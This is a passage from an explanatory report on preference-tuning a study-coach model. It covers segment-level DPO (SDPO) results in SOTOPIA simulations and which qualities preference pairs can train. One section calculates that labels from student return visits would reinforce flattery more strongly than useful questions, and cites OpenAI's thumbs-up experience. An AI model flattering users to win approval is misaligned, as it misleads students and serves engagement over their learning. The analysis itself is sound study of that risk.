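A pair of single replies can teach the coach to respond to anything earlier in the conversation, because both replies follow the same history. For example, it can teach the coach not to suggest flashcards again to a student who has already rejected them. Such a pair is less suitable when only later turns reveal whether a reply was good, since a question may look excellent but lead the student into ten minutes of irrelevant work.

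Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, compared pairs of single turns, whole dialogues and segments of a few turns. They used SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations in which two agents have private goals, such as getting a good price. GPT-4o scores how far an agent achieves its goal, from 0 to 10, and what happens to the relationship, from −5 to 5. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues by GPT-4 Turbo and then built segment pairs as follows:

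1. They took dialogues in which the agent scored below 7 on its goal, and GPT-4o identified a turn where the agent had made a mistake.
2. They restarted the dialogue just before that turn five times and kept the best continuation if it scored higher than the original.
3. GPT-4o selected the turns that explained the better result. These became the chosen segment, and the same number of turns from the original became the rejected one.

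The loss sums the usual DPO margins over the agent's turns in the segment. The two conversations differ after the segment's first turn, so the β · log Z(x) terms of ordinary DPO would no longer cancel. Ma and colleagues use a formulation in which every turn contributes the same constant. These constants cancel only if both segments have the same number of turns; five turns against three would leave two constants.

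The last column averages the goal and relationship scores with three partners: a copy of the agent, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

| Training after SFT | Goal, with a copy of itself | Goal, with GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.81 | 7.53 | 5.16 |
| Single turns (DPO) | 7.95 | 7.80 | 5.34 |
| Whole dialogues (ETO) | 8.29 | 8.02 | 5.45 |
| Whole dialogues (DMPO) | 8.28 | 8.00 | 5.43 |
| Segments (SDPO) | 8.56 | 8.13 | 5.63 |

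Preference pairs built from dialogue segments raised scores by 0.47 points on average, compared with 0.18 for single turns and just under 0.3 for whole dialogues. Supervised fine-tuning on the better dialogues raised them by only 0.01. When the pairs are whole dialogues, training treats even the good turns of a failed dialogue as rejected. The better dialogue may also have gone well because the partner happened to behave differently from the start.

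The methods ranked in the same order for a Mistral model, but the advantage of segments was smaller when the partner was GPT-4o mini, which was unfamiliar to the agents. Segments and single turns then produced almost the same relationship score (2.71 and 2.70), and whole dialogues lowered it slightly. GPT-4o both helped to choose the data and scored the results. All the methods also made the agents talk more, but segments still did better than the other multi-turn methods when the researchers ended dialogues after ten turns.

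Single-turn pairs are enough to tune the coach for engagement and conciseness. Multi-turn segments would be worth trying for a fault such as spending four turns on a study plan before finding out what the student has to learn. The developer would need a model to play the student, and would have to check that it accurately imitates real students' confusion and impatience.

### Outcomes outside the text

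SOTOPIA's goals are outcomes inside a simulation. With real students, the developer may care about exam results or return visits, and could label a reply as chosen if the student came back the next day. A short calculation shows why such labels are weak. Suppose 40% of students return after a plain reply, 44% after one with a useful question and 50% after one that flatters them. The developer compares each kind of reply with a plain one, using pairs of similar students, and keeps the pairs in which exactly one student returned. The reply with the feature is then chosen in this share of pairs:

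```
useful question:  0.44 · 0.60 / (0.44 · 0.60 + 0.56 · 0.40)  =  0.54
flattery:         0.50 · 0.60 / (0.50 · 0.60 + 0.50 · 0.40)  =  0.60
```

Although the question is useful, it is rejected in 46% of its pairs. The average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which determines the first training step, is 0.08 for the question and 0.20 for flattery. Training on labels from return visits would therefore reinforce flattery two and a half times as strongly as the question. More data would make both estimates more precise without changing their order. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings suggests that this is a realistic danger.

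Student outcomes are more useful for testing a coach trained on written criteria. The developer can randomly assign students to the old or the new coach and compare how many return or how well they do on a quiz. Detecting a rise in the return rate from 40% to 44% with 90% probability would take about 3,200 students in each group. If the new coach meets its criteria better but its students learn no more, the criteria need to change.

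### Which qualities to train with pairs

| Quality | Do pairs change it? | Evidence | What to use otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, interest and closing questions | Yes, often with few pairs | Yoon and colleagues; Soligo and colleagues | A prompt, which did better than DPO in the counseling study |
| A persistent character | Yes | *Open Character Training* | SFT in the new character after DPO |
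| Length | Yes, but they can overshoot | The bold-section experiment | SFT on replies of the right length, then rejected responses on both sides of it |
| Recovering after a bad start | Only partly | 38% of Gemma's continuations stayed frustrated | Pairs that begin after the mistake, though this is untested |
| Facts the model doesn't know | Probably little | Most of the gain in *Style-Debiased DPO* came before DPO | Source material in the prompt, or continued pretraining |
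| Facts the model knows but states unreliably | Yes, if the rejected answers are really wrong | *Style-Debiased DPO* | Source material in the prompt |
| Reasoning and code | Sometimes, with good chosen responses | Olmo 3 improved; Li and colleagues saw almost no change without targeted pairs | Reinforcement learning with answers a program can check |
| Knowing when a long answer is needed | Uncertain | Raina and colleagues give a reason for doubt; Jafari and colleagues found effects that vary with context | An instruction in the prompt, or a separate planner |
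| Reaching a goal over several turns | Somewhat with single turns, more with segments | Ma and colleagues, in simulated dialogues | Segment pairs, or a planner |
| Learning and return visits | Not shown here | Labels from such outcomes are noisy and can reward flattery | Written criteria for training, and a randomized trial to test the result |
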